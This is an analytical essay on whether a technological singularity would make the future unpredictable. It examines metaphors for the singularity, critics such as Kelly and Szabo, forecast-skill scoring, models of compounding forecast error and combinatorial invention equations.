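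LibreTexts, an online physics textbook, explains that a very distant observer could instead describe the black hole as an empty shell of matter that never quite fell through the horizon. Someone hovering just outside the horizon would see matter rush past at almost the speed of light. Both descriptions are legitimate, but the observers agree that the astronaut can't get back once she crosses the horizon, even if she doesn't notice it.

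Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, used a similar idea to reject the singularity altogether. In *The Singularity Is Always Near*, published on The Technium in 2006 and posted again in 2026, he compared it to a mirage that moves along with the people approaching it. His main argument was that an exponential curve seems to shoot up near its end, whenever the graph ends. If a technology doubles every two years, a graph of it up to 2006 is nearly flat for most of its length and then rises steeply, so a singularity seems to be just ahead. On a graph extended to 2026, the point for 2006 is in the flat part, at about a thousandth of the graph's height, and the steep part is in the 2020s. Kelly wrote that Benjamin Franklin could have drawn the same graph in 1800 and concluded that the singularity was happening then.

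Kelly also criticised Kurzweil's graph "Countdown to Singularity", which shows the intervals between major events in evolution and history getting shorter. The graph measures time backwards from the present on a logarithmic scale. When the blogger Kevin Drum extended the line, the singularity appeared to be happening now. Kurzweil replied that a straight line on such a graph cannot be extended in this way. He agreed with Kelly that the graph cannot date a future singularity.

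Kelly is right that an exponential curve has no special point. His argument doesn't apply to a hyperbolic curve, which reaches infinity on the same date wherever the graph ends. It also leaves out the effects of the growth. Kurzweil gave the example of the Arpanet, the forerunner of the internet. When it grew from 10,000 computers to 80,000 in three doublings, only a few thousand scientists cared. When the network later grew from 10 million to 80 million, the percentage growth was the same but the consequences were far greater. Smooth growth can cross a threshold that is important because of something outside the curve, such as how many people have a use for a network.

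Kelly considered another argument more important. He thought people cannot perceive a great transition while it is happening, because they can recognise it only with concepts they acquire afterwards. In his joke, a caveman announces to his friends that they are talking, and they don't know what he means. The example works because language presumably took many generations to develop. The people of Hiroshima noticed the atomic bomb without needing new concepts, and if a change comparable to language took ten years, the same people would live through it and could compare life before and after.

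A receding horizon is more like the horizon at sea, which sailors never reach, than the edge of a black hole, which an astronaut crosses at a definite moment. The difference matters for planning. If the limit is fixed at 2045, a forecaster could see twenty years ahead in 2025 but only ten in 2035. If the limit recedes, the forecaster can see twenty years ahead in both years.

Alexander Chislenko, who worked on artificial intelligence, preferred an idea closer to the horizon at sea, though he did not make that comparison himself. In the 1998 exchange he proposed the term "Concept Horizon" because it implies an observer, many possible points of entry and a position that nobody can reach. A chip designer and a retired teacher would have different concept horizons. Chislenko thought that the singularity had already arrived for most people, since they could not follow the trends shaping civilisation,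 and that the future would look about equally confusing to them however fast it changed. His term therefore describes an individual's understanding better than a date in history.

### Maxwell's singular points

The older idea of singular points fits unpredictability better than a black hole does. In *Essay for the Eranus Club on Science and Free Will*, a February 1873 talk in Cambridge, Maxwell called a system stable if a tiny change in its present state makes only a tiny difference later. In an unstable system, a tiny change can make a large difference within a finite time, so approximate knowledge of its present state is not enough to predict its future.

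Maxwell took one example from optics. When a ray of light passes through certain crystals, a small change in the direction it enters usually causes a small change in the direction it leaves, but near two special directions it causes a large one. He expected more complicated things to have many more of these singular points, and human beings to have more than any simpler organism. His other examples include the spore that blights a whole potato crop and the "little word which sets the world a fighting". According to the introduction to a Princeton page, *James Clerk Maxwell, essay on Determinism and Free Will*, the talk contains the essential ideas of modern chaos theory.

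Unlike the black hole metaphor, Maxwell's account explains why prediction fails. It also allows partial forecasts. Someone watching a rock balanced on a ridge can't tell which way it will roll, but can describe both valleys and warn the people who live in them. Transpolitica gives a similar example, in which a terrorist connects a nuclear bomb to a random trigger. Nobody can predict when the bomb will go off, but the result will clearly be terrible.

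People also have unusual power at singular points. Maxwell thought that all great human achievements depend on taking advantage of these points, since a small push is enough to decide a large outcome. People can sometimes remove the instability, too. He noted that chemists looked for a kind of guncotton that had never gone off by itself, even when carelessly made and stored, instead of trying very hard to predict when the explosive would go off.

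He also thought that singular points were isolated from one another and made up a negligible part of a life. Forecasters could therefore still predict the behaviour of crowds, and of individuals with settled characters acting in their usual way. They could no longer do so if technology produced singular points so often that few stable periods remained between them.

Vinge's main reason for expecting the future to be unpredictable is the arrival of superhuman minds. Maxwell's comparison does not cover this reason, because nothing about such a mind has to be small or delicately balanced. A weak chess player can't predict a grandmaster's next move even when the grandmaster would choose the same move every time.

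### Brand's defence and his warning

A metaphor might help readers even if it fits the facts badly. Brand thought the singularity metaphor worked because an effective metaphor hides distractions and reveals essential properties that are hard to see. He counted the question of how good the change is supposed to be for people among the distractions. Readers who set it aside could think about what happens if technology simply keeps accelerating.

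Brand also saw in black holes an image of social division. As a traveller falls in, gravity pulls harder on the nearer end of the body and stretches it. Brand imagined society stretched in the same way, with some people keeping up with new technology while others feel its pull but can no longer see it. Only those near the leading edge would then understand the world. The physics supports him on this point, since only an observer inside a horizon can see what is happening there, as a textbook passage on vCalc explains. The metaphor conveys this dependence on the observer well, and the dependence does not require anything to be unknowable to everybody.

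But Brand thought the prospect of a singularity was dangerous whether or not one ever comes. People who expect it, he wrote, treat what may happen decades from now "as not just unknown, but unknowable". Then "haste switches from a vice to a virtue", and conduct that people would once have called reckless becomes "swift and decisive action".

He gave no figures for this, but an example shows the reasoning. Suppose a government is considering a power station that will produce cheap electricity within ten years and waste that becomes expensive to store after forty. Ministers who believe that nothing beyond twenty years can be known will leave out the storage costs. They will still count the losses from waiting, which fall in the next few years, so the quickest option will look best.

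The same belief could just as well make people cautious. Drivers slow down in fog, and the less they can see, the more reason they have to slow down. An unknowable future favours haste only if people disregard what they cannot see. Brand himself drew the cautious conclusion. He assumed that humanity would somehow dodge the singularity, and thought one way to do so was to warn about it early and start building in correctives.

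### The complaint that the word stops people thinking

Hanson complained in 1998 that the word "unknowable" had become a mental block that kept many able people from thinking seriously past a certain point. He said many of Vinge's admirers regularly rebuked anyone who tried, and he asked Vinge to rebuke those admirers in turn. Bostrom also used the phrase "mental block" to describe making unpredictability part of the definition. Sandberg had observed that many discussions ended with the remark that nobody could predict anything about the world after the singularity. He compared this to ending an inquiry by saying "It is the Will of God", and thought it also made many people feel helpless.

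These reports come from three people who took part in such discussions, and nobody has measured how common the habit was. The exchange in which they complained offers some evidence against their reports, since its contributors speculated freely about economics, computation and the values of future minds. But people who had stopped thinking about the subject were unlikely to comment, so we can't tell from the exchange how many there were.

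Some readers may have the opposite problem and believe too much. In *Singular Simplicity*, the philosopher Alfred Nordmann (2008) wrote that the idea's "bold incredibility pushes aside incredulity". Someone who has accepted that unbelievable things will happen has less reason to doubt any particular one, such as tiny robots in the bloodstream that cure disease. Kelly noticed both attitudes in the version he attributed to Kurzweil and others. It holds that nobody can know what the world will be like after the singularity, but also that the people who reach it will be immortal, which nobody could know if the first claim were true.

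### The comparison with religion

Critics compare the singularity to the Rapture, when some Christians expect Jesus to lift believers into heaven, and one reason is the promise of immortality. As Kelly pointed out, each is a single event expected soon, and those who live to see it escape death. *The AI Apocalypse* (Thelot, 2026) likewise describes a techno-utopian dream in which technology will mend a broken world and free the mind from the body.

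In the 1998 exchange, the science-fiction writer David Brin wrote that people have always hoped to reach a higher state, first through prayer or moral discipline and later through knowledge, and he saw the singularity as part of this tradition. He listed Marxism, Freudian psychology, eugenics, nuclear power and space colonies among the causes in which clever people had put this hope, often with some contempt for the society around them. Yet Brin himself thought a singularity highly likely, because weapons of mass destruction were spreading and he believed humanity was doomed without a rapid growth in wisdom. He wrote that "the alternative is simply too awful to accept", which may be a reason to want a singularity but isn't evidence that one is coming.

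The resemblance to religion offers an explanation of why people might believe in a singularity without good evidence. That is a reason to check the evidence more carefully, but it doesn't show that the claim is false. Preachers have often warned that fire would fall from the sky, and astronomers still have good reasons to track asteroids. Readers can check, for instance, whether someone predicting a singularity names a date, and what happens when it passes. Vinge did commit himself to a range of years.

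### Other names for it

Several writers have proposed replacements for "singularity", but most name only one part of the idea. "Intelligence explosion", for example, names Good's mechanism. Its main defect is that it suggests a fast and destructive process, and Good's argument doesn't show that the process would be either.

In the 1998 exchange, Max More used "surge" for change that is much faster than today's but still continuous. The word suits people who expect acceleration without a break, but is of no use to those who expect one.

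Another contributor wanted to rename the singularity "the transcendence" or "the transcension", because the mathematical word encouraged apocalyptically minded people to expect everything to change at once. The new names would probably have made matters worse. Sandberg used "Transcension" for the version in which people become something completely different and unknowable, which he considered the most dangerous because it was so overwhelming. The writer Damien Broderick called the event "the Spike". Kelly thought critics used this name to hint at the Rapture, but Broderick said he meant the shape of the curve on a graph.

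"Phase transition" is a better metaphor. When water freezes, its temperature falls smoothly but its behaviour changes abruptly. In 2026 a reader of Kelly's reposted essay objected that Kelly had refuted only a claim about rates. The reader wondered whether the rules by which people coordinate might change suddenly while the underlying trend stayed smooth. Apparently Kelly himself replied, conceding that he had conflated the two ideas and adding that a phase transition could come any day now.

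The term "phase transition" does not imply opacity, though. Physicists can predict the freezing point of water and the properties of ice. Very pure water can stay liquid well below zero until a speck of dust makes it freeze. Physicists can't predict exactly when that will happen, but they know the result will be ice. A social phase transition would be harder to foresee, because nobody has seen the same society go through one before.

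"Prediction horizon" is the best of these terms for the claim about foresight. It names what is supposed to fail, and it prompts readers to ask how far ahead the horizon lies and for which questions, which "singularity" does not. If a writer says that the prediction horizon for chip prices is eight years, others can test that claim. The disadvantage is that "prediction horizon" has two meanings, so writers have to say which one they intend.

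Bostrom avoided the word "singularity" in *Superintelligence* (2014) for similar reasons. He thought people had used it confusedly in many different senses, and that it had taken on an almost millenarian air of technological utopia. Most of these meanings were irrelevant to his argument, so he chose more precise terms.

### The word in 2025 and 2026

The word has nevertheless returned to public debate, and its users often mean something that Vinge did not. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, began his June 2025 essay "The Gentle Singularity" with "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started." He then forecast systems that could work out new insights in 2026 and robots that could do tasks in the real world in 2027, although the physics, taken seriously, would suggest that nobody can tell what comes next. He also described progress as one smooth curve that looks vertical looking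 ahead and flat looking back. Kelly had used the same observation to argue that there was no singularity.

Altman therefore uses the event horizon to mean a point of no return and drops the idea of opacity. Kurzweil uses the metaphor similarly. In *Ray Kurzweil’s manifesto of technological utopia*, a review of his book *The Singularity Is Nearer*, Anna Sarosiek (2025) describes a future in which humanity goes beyond its limits. She criticises Kurzweil for neglecting the ethical and social problems this would bring, which assumes that people can identify some of those problems in advance.

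Others use the word even more loosely. Transpolitica reports that Singularity University, which teaches courses on new technology, applies it to any rapid disruption of a business, such as the replacement of film by digital photography. In 2026, another reader of Kelly's reposted essay suggested that the singularity might already have arrived, citing Moltbook, a social network for AI programs. About 1.5 million programs had registered within days of its launch that January. The reader was pointing to strange behaviour by machines, and did not say whether anyone could predict what would follow.

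Dejan Grba (2025), an artist and scholar, argues that speculation about superintelligence and the singularity influences research, drives AI industry practices and stirs political debate around the world. If he is right, the ambiguity has practical effects. On hearing that the singularity has begun, an investor may expect growth to continue along a smooth curve, while a legislator may conclude that events are already beyond anyone's control and that there is no longer much point in passing a law.

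## What it would mean for the future to be opaque to extrapolation

The claim that the future will be opaque needs a standard of failure, because everybody fails to foresee something. Forecasters use a modest standard, comparing a forecast with a baseline, which is a guess that takes no insight. They call the improvement over the baseline "forecast skill". One common baseline is "no change", which predicts that tomorrow's temperature will be the same as today's. Another is the historical frequency. If it has rained on 30% of April days, this baseline gives any April day a 30% chance of rain.

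### Scoring a forecast

For yes-or-no questions, forecasters often use the Brier score, which Glenn Brier proposed in 1950. The forecaster gives each event a probability between 0 and 1. The outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The score is the average squared difference between probability and outcome, so a perfect forecaster scores 0 and someone who is always certain and always wrong scores 1.

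Suppose 30% of new household gadgets catch on within five years. Several people judge the same ten gadgets, three of which will succeed. Someone who knows only the historical frequency answers 30% every time. Their squared error is 0.7² = 0.49 for each success and 0.3² = 0.09 for each failure, so their score, the average over all ten gadgets, is 0.21. A forecaster's skill is 1 minus the ratio of their score to this baseline.

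| Forecaster | Forecasts | Brier score | Skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 30% for all ten | 0.21 | 0 |
| Analyst | 70% for three gadgets, of which two succeed; 10% for the other seven, of which one succeeds | 0.154 | 27% |
| Pundit | 70% for three gadgets, of which one succeeds; 10% for the other seven, of which two succeed | 0.274 | −30% |
| Agnostic | 50% for all ten | 0.25 | −19% |

The gadgets the pundit favoured succeed only slightly more often than those he dismissed, and because he is confident, he scores worse than he would with no opinions. In an opaque future everyone is in his position, and nobody can do better than answering 30%. The analyst's result differs from the pundit's by only one gadget, so telling skill from luck takes far more than ten questions.

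In Hanson's 1998 exchange on Vinge's idea, the physicist Michael Nielsen used a less demanding standard for predictability. He took "unknowable" to mean unpredictable, and he thought an event was predictable to some degree if people had grounds to give different probabilities to different outcomes. Before the American presidential election of 1996, nobody could be certain that Bill Clinton would beat Bob Dole, but the evidence made it very likely. By this standard, complete unpredictability is an extraordinary claim, because it would require people to have no reason to think any possible future more likely than any other.

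Nielsen's test is a good answer to the claim that nothing can be known, but it is too easy for judging forecasters, because someone who answers 30% for every gadget passes it. *The ecological forecast limit revisited* (2024) uses a stricter test from climate research, in which a variable is predictable as long as the forecast probabilities differ from the long-run frequencies. Even then, the difference has to be in the right direction, as the pundit's score shows.

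### How far ahead skill lasts

The prediction horizon is the longest lead time at which forecasts of a given kind of question still beat a simple baseline. Lead time here means calendar time, however much change happens in it. *Rolling-Origin Validation Reverses Model Rankings in Multi-Step PM10 Forecasting* (2026) compares air-pollution forecasts and gives each model such a horizon, the furthest of seven steps ahead at which the model beats a forecast of "no change". A model that never does so has a horizon of zero. Each horizon applies only to the model tested, and a better model might have a longer horizon.

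*The ecological forecast horizon, and examples of its uses and determinants* (Petchey, Pontarp and colleagues, 2015) defines the horizon as the point at which forecasts stop being good enough for their purpose, so it depends on who is using them. The paper also explains that horizons are hard to extend in chaotic systems because small errors grow exponentially. If errors double every five days, halving the error in today's measurements extends the horizon by only five days. Weather forecasters have still pushed theirs back over several decades with faster computers and better use of observations.

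Forecasting skill can also disappear and come back further ahead, which a single date for the horizon doesn't show. Catt (2026), in *Forecastability as an Information-Theoretic Limit on Prediction*, works through a series with a twelve-step cycle, such as monthly sales. Someone who knows only this month's figure can account for about 24% of the variation in next month's, less than 0.1% of the variation six months ahead, and about 62% twelve months ahead. Similarly, people might be unable to predict a decade of upheaval but still able to predict some features of the world that follows it, such as those fixed by physical limits.

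Catt also shows why some questions defeat every method. Whatever evidence forecasters have, there is a maximum amount by which they can beat the baseline, and it equals the mutual information between the evidence E and the outcome Y:

I(Y; E) = H(Y) − H(Y | E)

H(Y) is the uncertainty about the outcome before anyone looks at the evidence, and H(Y | E) is the average uncertainty that remains after. A question with even odds has one bit of uncertainty. If the evidence always shifts the odds to 90–10 one way or the other, 0.47 bits remain, so the evidence provides 0.53 bits of information. The equality is exact only for a scoring rule based on logarithms. But if the evidence provides almost no information about the outcome, no method can do materially better than the baseline under any scoring rule.

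The future can be defined as opaque if no forecasting method available to human planners beats a simple baseline on the questions they must decide.

This definition needs another condition, because a baseline can be unbeatable either when a question is too hard to predict or when it is easy. Hardly anyone can beat "no change" as a forecast of a share's price tomorrow. Nobody can beat it as a forecast of whether the stock market will exist next month, but only because it is almost certainly right. The future is opaque only if the baseline is also too inaccurate to plan by. That depends on the user's needs, which Petchey and colleagues also take into account.

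A forecast can beat the baseline and still be too imprecise for a planner. In Germany in the autumn of 1923, when prices doubled within days, anyone who expected them to rise easily beat a forecast of "no change", so the future wasn't opaque. Yet nobody could say what a loaf would cost in a month, and a baker couldn't sign a contract knowing only that the price would be higher.

Nobody can calculate the mutual information for an event that happens once, because there are no similar cases from which to estimate it. Failed forecasts don't prove that the future is opaque, since the next method might work. Anyone who claims that a technological singularity will make the future opaque therefore needs an argument about how that future will come about.

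### Claims that are easily confused with opacity

The novelists whom Vinge cited had failed to imagine the coming century, but their failure does not show that it was unpredictable. For decades, meteorologists thought that detailed weather forecasts could not work beyond about two weeks. *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (Vonich and Hakim, 2025) traces that limit to a 1966 study in which errors in an early computer model doubled every five days, so the limit was itself an extrapolation.

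Vonich and Hakim used GraphCast, a machine-learning weather model, to test how far ahead the weather can be predicted. For dates throughout 2020, they ran a forecast, compared it with the weather that followed, and repeatedly adjusted the starting conditions to reduce the error. The average error at ten days fell by 86%, and some skill lasted beyond 30 days. However, they knew the outcome when they made the adjustments, which real forecasters don't. Some of the adjustments also made up for faults in GraphCast, since the same starting conditions reduced the errors of a second model by at most 21%. The experiment suggests that the weather four weeks ahead is more predictable than meteorologists thought, although nobody yet knows how to find such starting conditions in time to use them. This gives some reason to doubt claims that no future forecaster will ever pass a certain limit.

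A future can also be predictable in aggregate but not in detail. Scientists can forecast the climate in fifty years even though they can't forecast the weather in a few weeks. The United Nations' climate panel, the IPCC (2007), explained this by noting that nobody can predict the age at which a particular man will die, but the average for men in industrialised countries is about 75. *Reservoir Computing as a Tool for Climate Predictability Studies* (2021) describes two kinds of predictability that the meteorologist Edward Lorenz distinguished in 1975. The first kind comes from knowing the present state of the system, and chaos limits it. The second comes from knowing how the system responds to outside influences, such as greenhouse gases. A climate forecast for 2076 requires an assumption about emissions, which depend on politics and technology, but no information about today's clouds.

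Aggregates are easier to predict only when individual surprises cancel out. An insurer that covers a thousand scattered houses, each with a 1% chance of burning down in the next year, can expect about ten fires, give or take about three. If the houses stand in one dry valley and the only danger is a wildfire that would destroy them all, the expected number of houses burned is still ten, but the actual number will be zero or a thousand. The arrival of superintelligence would resemble the wildfire, because it would affect many parts of life at once. So the success of climate forecasts doesn't show that forecasts of society's averages would still be reliable after superintelligence arrived.

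Being unable to predict something is different from being unable to understand it. A lottery is easy to understand, but nobody can predict the winning number. Sailors can use a tide table without knowing what causes the tides. Nielsen's terms blurred this difference by giving the name "Incomprehensibility Hypothesis" to the claim that people won't be able to make predictions once AI is dominant, although he also warned that understanding something doesn't always make it predictable. Bostrom distinguished the two, granting that people might never grasp what it is like to be a superhuman mind, but he thought they could still usefully predict much of its behaviour.

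Vinge's milder claim of 1998, that progress would become less understandable, is about comprehension. Hanson found little to object to in it and concluded that Vinge did not literally mean "unknowable". Hanson's reading was mostly right, but Vinge also wrote that his intuition still supported the strong version, while a more level-headed view seemed increasingly plausible to him. Someone can accept the milder claim and still expect planners to keep making good forecasts about a world they find bewildering.

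Predicting something is different from controlling it. Astronomers can predict an eclipse but can't prevent it, while a driver can usually steer through traffic without being able to predict what it will do in the next ten minutes. People can also make something predictable by controlling it, so a government can predict the speed limit because it sets it. But control always requires some prediction, because the driver has to know that turning the wheel left will turn the car left. A future that was opaque in every respect, including the effects of people's own actions, would therefore be beyond their control, though they may keep a good deal of control if the opacity is less complete.

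The most important confusion about the singularity is to mistake the failure of extrapolation for the failure of every method of prediction. In the 1998 exchange, Chislenko recalled working out with his son when the boy would be as big as an average giraffe if he kept doubling his height every five years. Anyone who knows how children grow can make a better prediction, and can even say roughly when the trend will end. Von Foerster's population curve failed in the same way, and demographers who knew how long a pregnancy lasts could say by when it would have to fail. Vinge's own account of his metaphor fits this distinction. He wrote that a singularity in mathematics and physics suggested to him a place where "a smooth simple model fails and some more complicated description is necessary". If people can find that description, the future is not opaque to them even though it is opaque to extrapolation.

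### Opaque to whom?

An English farmer in 1300, asked what most people would do for a living in 1900, would probably have said that they would work the land, as nearly everyone he knew did. By 1900 only about one English worker in ten did so. A scholar at Oxford would have done no better, because nothing that anyone knew in 1300 pointed to factories and railways. A statistician in 1890 could have answered the question from the census. The same year can therefore be opaque to extrapolation from six hundred years away and fairly predictable from ten years away.

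The farmer's ignorance also did him no harm. His decisions concerned the next harvest, or at most the land his grandchildren would inherit, and the past was a good guide for those decisions. He could also have correctly predicted some things about 1900, such as that people would still eat bread and bury their dead.

An isolated people about to meet an industrial one are in a worse position, because the change will come within the period they are planning for. On the morning before the first steamship appears, the inhabitants of a remote island have good reason to expect next year to be like the last. The ship's captain has seen other landings and could forecast much of what will follow, including trade in metal tools, epidemics and perhaps foreign rule. The same future is opaque to the islanders but not to him, and it would become less opaque to them if he told them what he knew and they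 believed him.

Catt's limit depends on the evidence a forecaster has, so it allows for this. Claims about the singularity usually don't. Engineers at a leading AI laboratory may know things about next year's systems that a legislator can't find out, so the future is more opaque to the legislator than to them. It is much harder to show that the future will be opaque to everybody, including people who can ask the engineers.

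### Szabo's objection

Nick Szabo, a computer scientist and legal scholar, argued in a blog post that opacity in this sense would be nothing new. If a singularity is a point past which people can't predict, he wrote, the stock market is "an ongoing, rolling singularity", and so are most aspects of the weather. He also pointed to futurists' poor record of prediction.

When a reader replied that people at least have a general idea of what the world will be like, Szabo doubted it. He asked how many people in the 1440s had pictured a society in which most people could read, and how many in the early 1950s had pictured life after the sexual revolution. Such changes have happened for a very long time, and he saw no reason to call them singularities. He described them as "unpredictably unpredictable, not predictably unpredictable". People who forecast a singularity claim to know roughly when foresight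 will fail, but nobody could have known that before these earlier changes.

Another reader objected that markets and the weather have many predictable features. Share prices tend to rise over long periods, and investors know that extreme swings happen more often than a bell curve suggests. Scientists debate whether the world will warm by a few degrees, not by a million. The objection is correct, but it doesn't answer Szabo's historical examples, in which the general shape of society changed and hardly anyone had expected it.

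Unpredictability is old, and people have had a long time to arrange their lives around the questions they can't answer. Savers who can't predict share prices spread their money over many companies, and farmers who can't predict hail insure their crops. These arrangements depend on other questions that people answer well, such as whether courts will enforce the insurance contract and whether money will still buy food. The situation would be new if people lost the ability to answer many of those questions at once, even about the near future.

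What counts as short range depends on the planning lead time, the time between committing to a decision and its taking effect. Suppose a city needs four years to build a secondary school and pupils start at eleven. The children who will start when it opens are seven now, and the city can count them. Birth records let it forecast the number of new pupils up to eleven years ahead. If rapid change cut this horizon to six years, the city could still plan its school. If the horizon fell to two years, perhaps because nobody knew whether families would still send their children to school, the city would have to commit the money without knowing whether anyone would use the building.

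Szabo's examples mostly fall on the safe side of this line. Literacy spread over centuries, and the people who built schools during that time could predict the next few years well enough to plan them. But his objection still puts the burden of proof on those who expect a singularity, because they can't support their case by citing things nobody could ever predict. They have to show that after some date, for most of the questions human planners now answer well, no method available to any planner will beat a simple baseline at the planning lead time, and that the baseline will be too inaccurate to plan by. If they expect knock-on effects to cause this, they have to show that present evidence will stop being useful for predicting outcomes before decisions based on it can take effect. If they expect superintelligence to cause it, they have to show that everything people can learn about a better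 mind, including its goals and the physical limits it faces, will leave people with almost no information about the outcomes they have to plan for.

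## The argument that knock-on effects shorten the range of prediction

A knock-on effect is a change that one technology causes in the conditions under which people develop or use others. Cheap computer chips let biologists read whole genomes, for example, and genome data then changed how companies search for drugs. In 1999 Brand reported that some people expected computing, biotechnology and nanotechnology to bring about a singularity together, "each accelerating the other". The argument that such effects will make the future opaque does not need a machine cleverer than its makers. It has five premises:

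1. Technologies alter one another's development and use.
2. The possible interactions far outnumber the technologies.
3. Errors about early effects compound in forecasts of later ones.
4. Technological change is quickening.
5. Human planning does not quicken with it.

The conclusion is that people will no longer be able to predict as far ahead as they have to plan, so they will have to commit to projects before they can tell how the projects will turn out.

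A set of n technologies contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs that might interact, so ten technologies form 45 pairs and a hundred form 4,950. A forecaster who follows a hundred technologies instead of ten therefore has 110 times as many pairs to consider. A hundred technologies also form 161,700 groups of three.

The World Economic Forum's *We're moving fast. But nobody knows where we're going* applies the argument to someone planning for retirement, who has to guess how long she will live and at what age people will stop working. It says that forecasters fail because of "the interplay and layering of these inventions", and that a list of the big inventions to come would not be enough to prevent this. A thirty-year-old saving for old age needs forecasts that hold for half a century, so a shorter horizon would spoil her plans before most other plans.

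### From the cheap car to the sport utility vehicle

Henry Ford began selling the Model T in 1908, and within about twenty years there was roughly one car for every five Americans. Cars made it practical to live far from work, and by 1970 more Americans lived in suburbs than in central cities. Suburban life used a great deal of petrol, and the country came to import about a third of its oil. In October 1973, during a war between Israel and its neighbours, Arab producers stopped selling oil to the United States. Prices roughly quadrupled, and in 1975 Congress passed a fuel economy law to save petrol. The law allowed looser standards for light trucks than for cars, which gave manufacturers a reason to design heavier family vehicles that counted as trucks. Partly as a result, light trucks made up about half of new sales by the early 2000s.

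Suppose an observer in 1908 had an 80% chance of foreseeing each link in this chain, provided she had foreseen the ones before it. Five links follow the cheap car: the suburbs, the oil imports, the embargo, the fuel law and the heavier vehicles. Her chance of foreseeing all five would have been 33%, and with ten links it would have been 11%. Her real chances were far worse, because several links depended on things that had little to do with cars, such as a war and the wording of a statute.

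A forecaster could still have predicted that cars would bring crowded roads and fewer horses. The chain of effects took most of a century, and nobody had to foresee all of it. A developer who laid out a suburb in 1950 needed to know where people would want to live in 1960, but the fuel law of 1975 made no difference to his decision. The history of the car supports the premise that errors compound, but it doesn't show that people became unable to predict as far ahead as they needed to plan.

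### How fast errors grow

A small model shows how compounding errors and quickening change work together. It is the author's own illustration, and nobody has measured its constants for a society. Forecasters never know the present exactly, so they start with some error e0. Suppose that this error grows at a rate r, so that after t years it is e0 × e^(rt). If forecasters can tolerate an error of up to E, their forecasts are good enough for H years, where

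H = ln(E/e0) / r.

When E is the error of a simple baseline, H is the prediction horizon.

Suppose forecasters can tolerate an error a hundred times the initial one. If r is 0.1, errors double about every seven years and the horizon is 46 years. If r is 1, errors double about every eight months and the horizon is 4.6 years. As with the weather, better data help only a little. Cutting the initial error to a tenth adds 2.3/r years to the horizon, which is 23 years if r is 0.1 but only 2.3 years if r is 1. Forecasters would have to make the initial error a billion billion times smaller to see 46 years ahead when r is 1.

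The rate r may itself rise as change quickens. If it starts at 0.1 and grows by 5% a year, the horizon shrinks like this:

| Years from now | Horizon at that time | Furthest year in view |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 24 years | 24 |
| 20 | 12.6 years | 33 |
| 40 | 5.7 years | 46 |
| 60 | 2.3 years | 62 |

In this case, there is no fixed date beyond which prediction is impossible. Each year forecasters can see less far ahead, but the furthest date they can see still moves forward. Longer projects are affected sooner. After about 26 years, forecasts no longer cover the ten years needed to build a power station, and after about 48 years they no longer cover the four years needed to build a school.

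The model has a wall only if r becomes infinite at some date t*. If r rises as c/(t* − t), which is hyperbolic growth, the horizon is a fixed share of the time left:

H = (t* − t) × [1 − (e0/E)^(1/c)]

Suppose that t* is 40 years away and c is 4, so that r starts at 0.1 as before. With a hundredfold margin, the share is 68%, so forecasters can see 27 years ahead now, 6.8 years when ten years remain, and about eight months when one year remains. Cutting the initial error to a tenth raises the share to 82%, but no improvement in the data raises it to 100%, so forecasters can never see past t*. This version of the model resembles Vinge's "opaque wall", but it requires the error's growth rate to become infinite, which no real rate does.

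The assumption that errors grow exponentially is well supported for the weather but much less so for societies. Sotala, in *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* (2016), quotes the machine-learning researcher Neil Lawrence, who expects uncertainty to build up in any forecast until it overwhelms the prediction, after which more computing power does not help. Sotala accepts that such limits exist and thinks they could apply to societies too, but points out that people may still be far from reaching them. He cites a forecasting tournament in which the best participants predicted events 300 days away more accurately than the others predicted events 100 days away, so the range of prediction depends on the forecaster as well as on the world.

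Some errors in social forecasts also correct themselves. A forecaster who fails to foresee a jump in the price of oil will be badly wrong for a few years. But a high price leads companies to drill more wells and drivers to use less petrol, which pushes the price back down. The error eventually stops growing, and a long-run average may then be accurate enough to plan by.

### Models of combinatorial invention

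Economists and biologists have tried to make the claim about interactions more exact. In *Recombinant Growth* (1998), the economist Martin Weitzman treated new ideas as crosses between pairs of old ones, much as plant breeders cross existing varieties. The number of possible crosses soon grows faster than any constant percentage rate. However, somebody has to pay to develop each cross into something useful, and in Weitzman's model this cost eventually limits the economy to exponential growth. An idea that nobody has developed has no knock-on effects, so a growing stock of untried combinations does not by itself make the future harder to predict.

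The biologist Stuart Kauffman allows combinations of any size. He uses the term "adjacent possible" for everything that lies one step away from what already exists. Cortês, Kauffman and colleagues (2022), in *The TAP equation*, study a formula for how the number of items M grows from one step to the next:

M(t+1) = M(t) × (1 − μ) + Σ α_i × C(M(t), i)

Here μ is the fraction of items that become obsolete at each step. C(M, i) is the number of ways to choose i items out of M, and α_i is the share of those combinations that lead to something new. The sum runs over combinations of every size from two items to all M.

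If every combination succeeds and nothing becomes obsolete, two items become 3, then 7, then 127 and then about 10^38. A lower success rate delays the explosion but doesn't prevent it. If one combination in a hundred succeeds, a long period of slow growth ends in an explosion at step 85. If one in ten thousand succeeds, the explosion comes at step 7,800. Each new item at least doubles the number of possible combinations, because inventors can try every old combination with or without it. The next item therefore takes at most half as long to appear. *Modelling Singularities in Macroevolution* (2024) derives from the equation that the number of items becomes infinite at a finite date when time runs continuously instead of in steps.

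Obsolescence makes surprisingly little difference. In the example with a success rate of one in a hundred, the items die out if the rate of obsolescence exceeds 0.5% a step. At 0.4999%, the explosion still comes, at step 686.

One variant best supports the claim that the future will be opaque to extrapolation. Cortês and colleagues let each item also produce new ones by itself, as when a company improves its own product, at a rate of 1% a step, and they let only one in a million combinations succeed. The number of items grows almost exactly exponentially until it explodes at about step 210, and the smooth part of the curve gives "essentially no warning". A forecaster who extrapolated 1% growth would be very accurate until just before the explosion. Extrapolation therefore fails in this variant, although someone who knew the equation could calculate when the explosion would come.

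The equation's supporters think it describes real history. *Biocosmology* (2022), another paper from Kauffman's circle, reports that human technological development has behaved as the equation describes. Andrecut (2023), in *Reaction Diffusion TAP*, presents the equation as an attempt to explain the sudden increase in the number and complexity of products during the Industrial Revolution. This is weak evidence, because many formulas produce a long flat stretch followed by a steep rise, and there is no agreed way to count technologies.

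The equation also leaves out the number of inventors and most of what they spend their time and money on. It assumes that any set of items can combine and that testing the combinations takes no time or money. Cortês and colleagues suggest a version in which inventors are scarce, but leave it for later work. *Modelling Singularities in Macroevolution* mentions research in which items age, which sometimes prevents the infinity. Andrecut models innovation spreading from place to place, and finds waves that can keep invention going in one region or end in extinction.

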